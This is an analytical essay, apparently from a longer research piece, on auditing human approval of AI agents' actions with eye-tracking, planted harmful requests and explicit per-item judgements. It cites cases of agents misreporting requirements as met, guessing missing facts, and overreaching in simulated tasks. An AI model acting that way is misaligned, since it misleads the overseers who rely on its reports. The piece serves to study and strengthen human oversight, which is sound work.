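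Dwell time on the fault may still be informative despite the weak result for gaze, because Dissanayake and colleagues measured general patterns, such as fixations per minute over a whole task, and not how long people looked at the faulty line. Someone could fixate at the same rate while reading that line, the task instructions or the agent's reply. Smith and colleagues did measure gaze on the faulty line and found a difference. Khojah and colleagues also cite a study by Chandrika and colleagues for a correlation between time spent fixating on faulty code and the number of bugs found. Neither result comes from people approving an agent's actions, so the most relevant measurement, dwell time on the fault during such approvals, is still missing.

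### A better display and the same missed errors

If reviewers miss faults because important details are hard to find, a clearer display should help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its steps as text and screenshots. In their first study, 12 employees of a technology company used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three of those six users noticed.

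The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and marked each as met, unknown or contradicted. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked each item to the relevant screenshot or text. Another 12 people used both displays to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

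| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average time when accepting a wrong answer | 252 s | 234 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new display, people found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations. That gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. They accepted just as many wrong answers as before and were 0.85 standard deviations more confident about them. All these effects are uncertain because there were only 12 participants. The interval for speed includes zero, and the interval for confidence barely excludes it.

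The added confidence may have come partly from the green ticks beside requirements that the agent reported as met. A requirement got a tick even if that report was wrong, so a reviewer could look at every tick and read the explanation beside it without discovering any of the agent's errors.

In this experiment, review time did not distinguish people who caught an error from people who missed it. With the new display, they averaged 230 and 234 seconds respectively. This may differ from Dissanayake and colleagues' result partly because participants only had to give a verdict, not fix anything. They also had a soft limit of five minutes per task, which would have narrowed the differences. An auditor shouldn't assume that spending longer on a review made it better.

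### A procedure for an auditor

An auditor who has a gaze recording of an approval could go through it in five steps.

1. Check that the recording is good enough to tell one line from the next. In *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures*, a 2026 study of novice programmers, the tracker's error was 0.7 degrees, or 0.6 of a line of code, and the researchers spaced the lines widely to allow for it. *An Eye for Trust*, a 2026 study of code review, describes a tracker that can place gaze on a single line of 10-point text, but that is what the equipment can do at its best. Uwano and colleagues discarded any review in which more than 30% of the samples were invalid. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity*, a 2024 study of code reading, used software to correct the positions of fixations, and excluded data when it couldn't match fixations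 to lines with confidence. If a recording fails this check, a missing fixation means nothing.

2. Mark the element that decides the case, without looking at the gaze data first. In the example, this is `rm -rf` together with `../data`. If the auditor marks the whole command, a look at `build` will count as a look at the problem. If the deciding fact is in a file that the request doesn't show, gaze on the request can't settle the matter, and the auditor should check whether the reviewer opened the file.

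3. If the gaze never reached the element, treat this as strong evidence that the reviewer did not evaluate it. On lung CT, a lack of gaze coverage was far stronger evidence of a miss than coverage was of a detection. There are exceptions. Readers can identify a short word while looking at the one before it, so the auditor should allow a margin around a single character or a brief option. The reviewer may also have read the same command a minute earlier, in the agent's plan.

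4. If the gaze reached the element but left too soon for anyone to read it, draw the same conclusion. The half-second threshold from chest films has no special meaning here. A better minimum would come from asking other people to read the same text and explain what it does, then timing the fastest who get it right. People familiar with a project can recognise its usual commands very quickly, so they should be among those timed.

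5. If the gaze stayed long enough to read the element, treat the question as undetermined and look for other evidence. A long look doesn't count for or against the reviewer. In radiology, long looks at unreported spots were more common for nodules than for normal tissue, so a long look followed by approval might even be a reason to check the action again.

The auditor has to apply the same steps to approvals that turned out well. Otherwise reviewers will face questions about their gaze only after something has gone wrong, and the auditor will never learn how often people approve harmless commands without reading them.

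### Two hundred wrong approvals

Suppose an auditor skips the last step and accepts looking as proof of review. Suppose the organisation has planted harmful requests among its agents' real ones, reviewers have wrongly approved 200 of them, and these errors split in the same proportions as the missed nodules in the 1978 study.

| Gaze on the harmful detail | Wrong approvals | Certified if any look counts as review | Certified if only a long look counts |
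|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Long | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 200 | 140 | 90 |

An auditor who counts any look as a review would certify 140 of the 200 wrong approvals. An auditor who requires a long look would still certify 90. Because the 1978 study was so small, the 95% intervals for these totals are wide, at 96 to 170 for any look and 52 to 132 for a long one. The radiologists whom Manning and colleagues studied in 2004 looked at every nodule they missed. If the errors split as theirs did, the auditor would certify all 200 wrong approvals when counting any look and 130 when requiring a long one.

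The gaze record is still useful. Suppose the organisation planted 1,000 harmful requests, and reviewers wrongly approved 200 and caught the other 800, always after a long look at the harmful detail. Before seeing any gaze data, the auditor would put the chance of a wrong approval at 20%. A look of any length lowers it to 15% (140 out of 940), and a long look lowers it to 10% (90 out of 890). With no look, the chance is 100%, but only because the example assumes that reviewers looked at the harmful detail in every request they rejected.

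### Planted errors, reasons and explicit judgements

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch harmful actions is to plant some among the actions they review. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, which planted errors can test for. In an experiment by Yan, cited by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

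To keep the test safe, the software must block a planted action even if the reviewer approves it. The test also needs many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 18 out of 20, the 95% interval for their true catch rate runs from 70% to 97%. The test measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that were planted, so someone who reliably spots deleted folders may still miss a subtle leak of customer data.

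Planting errors also changes how people review. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants resolved 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. They may have improved through suspicion or practice. The effect of a visible failure seemed to fade fast. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though only six people faced that second situation. Frequent planted errors could therefore be good training, but they would make reviewers look more alert than they are when errors are rare.

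When a reviewer misses a planted error, the auditor can warn them and ask them to look again. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, a 2021 experiment, did this with developers who had missed a planted vulnerability. *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, a 2022 paper on developers' views of security, summarises the experiment as finding that developers often missed an easy vulnerability, but that many could identify it when told there was one. The second look can separate two cases that gaze alone can't. A reviewer who then finds the error had the knowledge but wasn't applying it, while one who still can't find it may need training or information that the approval request doesn't show.

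Telling people in advance what to look for can help them avoid misses. *Less is More*, a 2022 experiment on code review, found that developers were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability when instructed to focus on security. Those who missed one vulnerability without such instructions most often said they had been concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. With instructions, only one person gave that explanation, but six still said they had overlooked the vulnerability and four said they lacked the knowledge to spot it.

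Another option is to ask reviewers for a reason, but this works only if the question is specific. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical, which could be said of almost any task. "Which folders will this command delete?" is better than "Why is this safe?" because an auditor can mark the answer right or wrong. By asking it, an auditor would have caught Reviewers L and M, and Reviewer N too if N didn't know what the dots meant. The auditor would not have caught someone who knew which folder the command would delete but wrongly believed that nobody needed it.

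Reviewers can also give an explicit verdict on each item. Wu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *GazeXPErT*, a collection of eye-tracking recordings from cancer scans, because they don't accept a long look as proof of recognition. Thirteen readers examined 346 whole-body scans. When they saw a suspicious spot, they pressed a key to select it, and software drew a box around the nearest candidate. They then accepted, rejected or resized the box. The data contain 9,030 accepted and 2,658 rejected selections.

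The key presses were more reliable than gaze position would have been. In the last quarter of a second before readers selected a lesion, their recorded gaze was on average 1.2 degrees from its centre. The last recorded gaze point fell on the lesion only 6% of the time. An auditor who required gaze to land exactly on the target would have concluded that these readers were looking elsewhere when they selected it.

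An approval screen could work in a similar way, by listing each folder a command will delete and asking for a separate decision on each. This would be better evidence of review than one click on Allow, because it would show that the reviewer at least responded to `../data`, though not that they thought about it. The median time to annotate a lesion in GazeXPErT was 0.81 seconds, and a bored reviewer could click through a list of folders just as fast. The reviewer could also judge only the items that the software listed, so they would give no verdict on a side effect that the agent left out, just as Wu and colleagues' readers gave none on lesions they never selected.

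### Satisfying a gaze rule without thinking

People who know their gaze is being judged may change where they look without changing how they think. If software keeps the Allow button grey until a reviewer has looked at the command for two seconds, reviewers will learn to stare at the command for that long. They can do this without meaning to cheat, because someone waiting for a button to light up will naturally rest their eyes on the text that enables it. Similarly, reminders kept the drivers in Victor and colleagues' study looking at the road, but many still crashed.

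This would weaken the evidence the rule relies on. In the 200-error example, 110 wrong approvals involved a brief look or none. If the reviewers in half of those cases stared long enough to satisfy the rule but thought no harder about the command, they would catch no more errors, and the auditor would certify 145 wrong approvals instead of 90.

Making the rule stricter wouldn't help much. An auditor could require fixations on every word, or the kind of backward eye movements that successful programmers make, but people can move their eyes along a line without taking it in. A stricter rule would also penalise skilled reviewers, who may understand a familiar command at a glance. It would be safer to use gaze only to identify approvals where the reviewer can't have read the important part, and not to reward long looks. People could still defeat this by looking at everything, but they would gain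 nothing by looking for longer than it takes to read.

### The best use of gaze

The best argument for recording gaze is that it can reveal an unread detail before the agent acts. Planted errors measure a reviewer's average performance but can't show whether the reviewer read a particular real request. An eye tracker can often show that a reviewer didn't read the request, without interrupting reviewers who did. Software could then hold the request and point to the part the reviewer skipped. Wu and colleagues put the price of eye trackers at $200 to $20,000, although a cheap one may not be accurate enough for closely spaced text.

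Software may also be able to learn gaze patterns that are more informative than total dwell time. Wu and colleagues trained a model to tell from gaze whether a reader was acting on a particular lesion or looking at another bright spot. Its AUC was 0.75, well above chance but too low to certify an individual approval. It might be good enough to help choose which approvals a second person should check.

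Gaze can also help designers decide what to do about the planted errors that reviewers miss. Radiologists first classified misses for a similar purpose. If most reviewers never look at the last folder in a long command, the designer should move it or make it stand out. If they read it and approve the command anyway, a brighter colour won't help, and they may need a preview of what the command will delete or a way to undo it.

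In the example with 1,000 planted errors, reviewers caught 800 of the 940 they looked at, or 85%. If a prompt made them look at the other 60 and they caught the same share, they would stop about 51 more harmful actions. The real gain would probably be smaller, because reviewers may give a detail less thought when they look at it only because they were prompted to.
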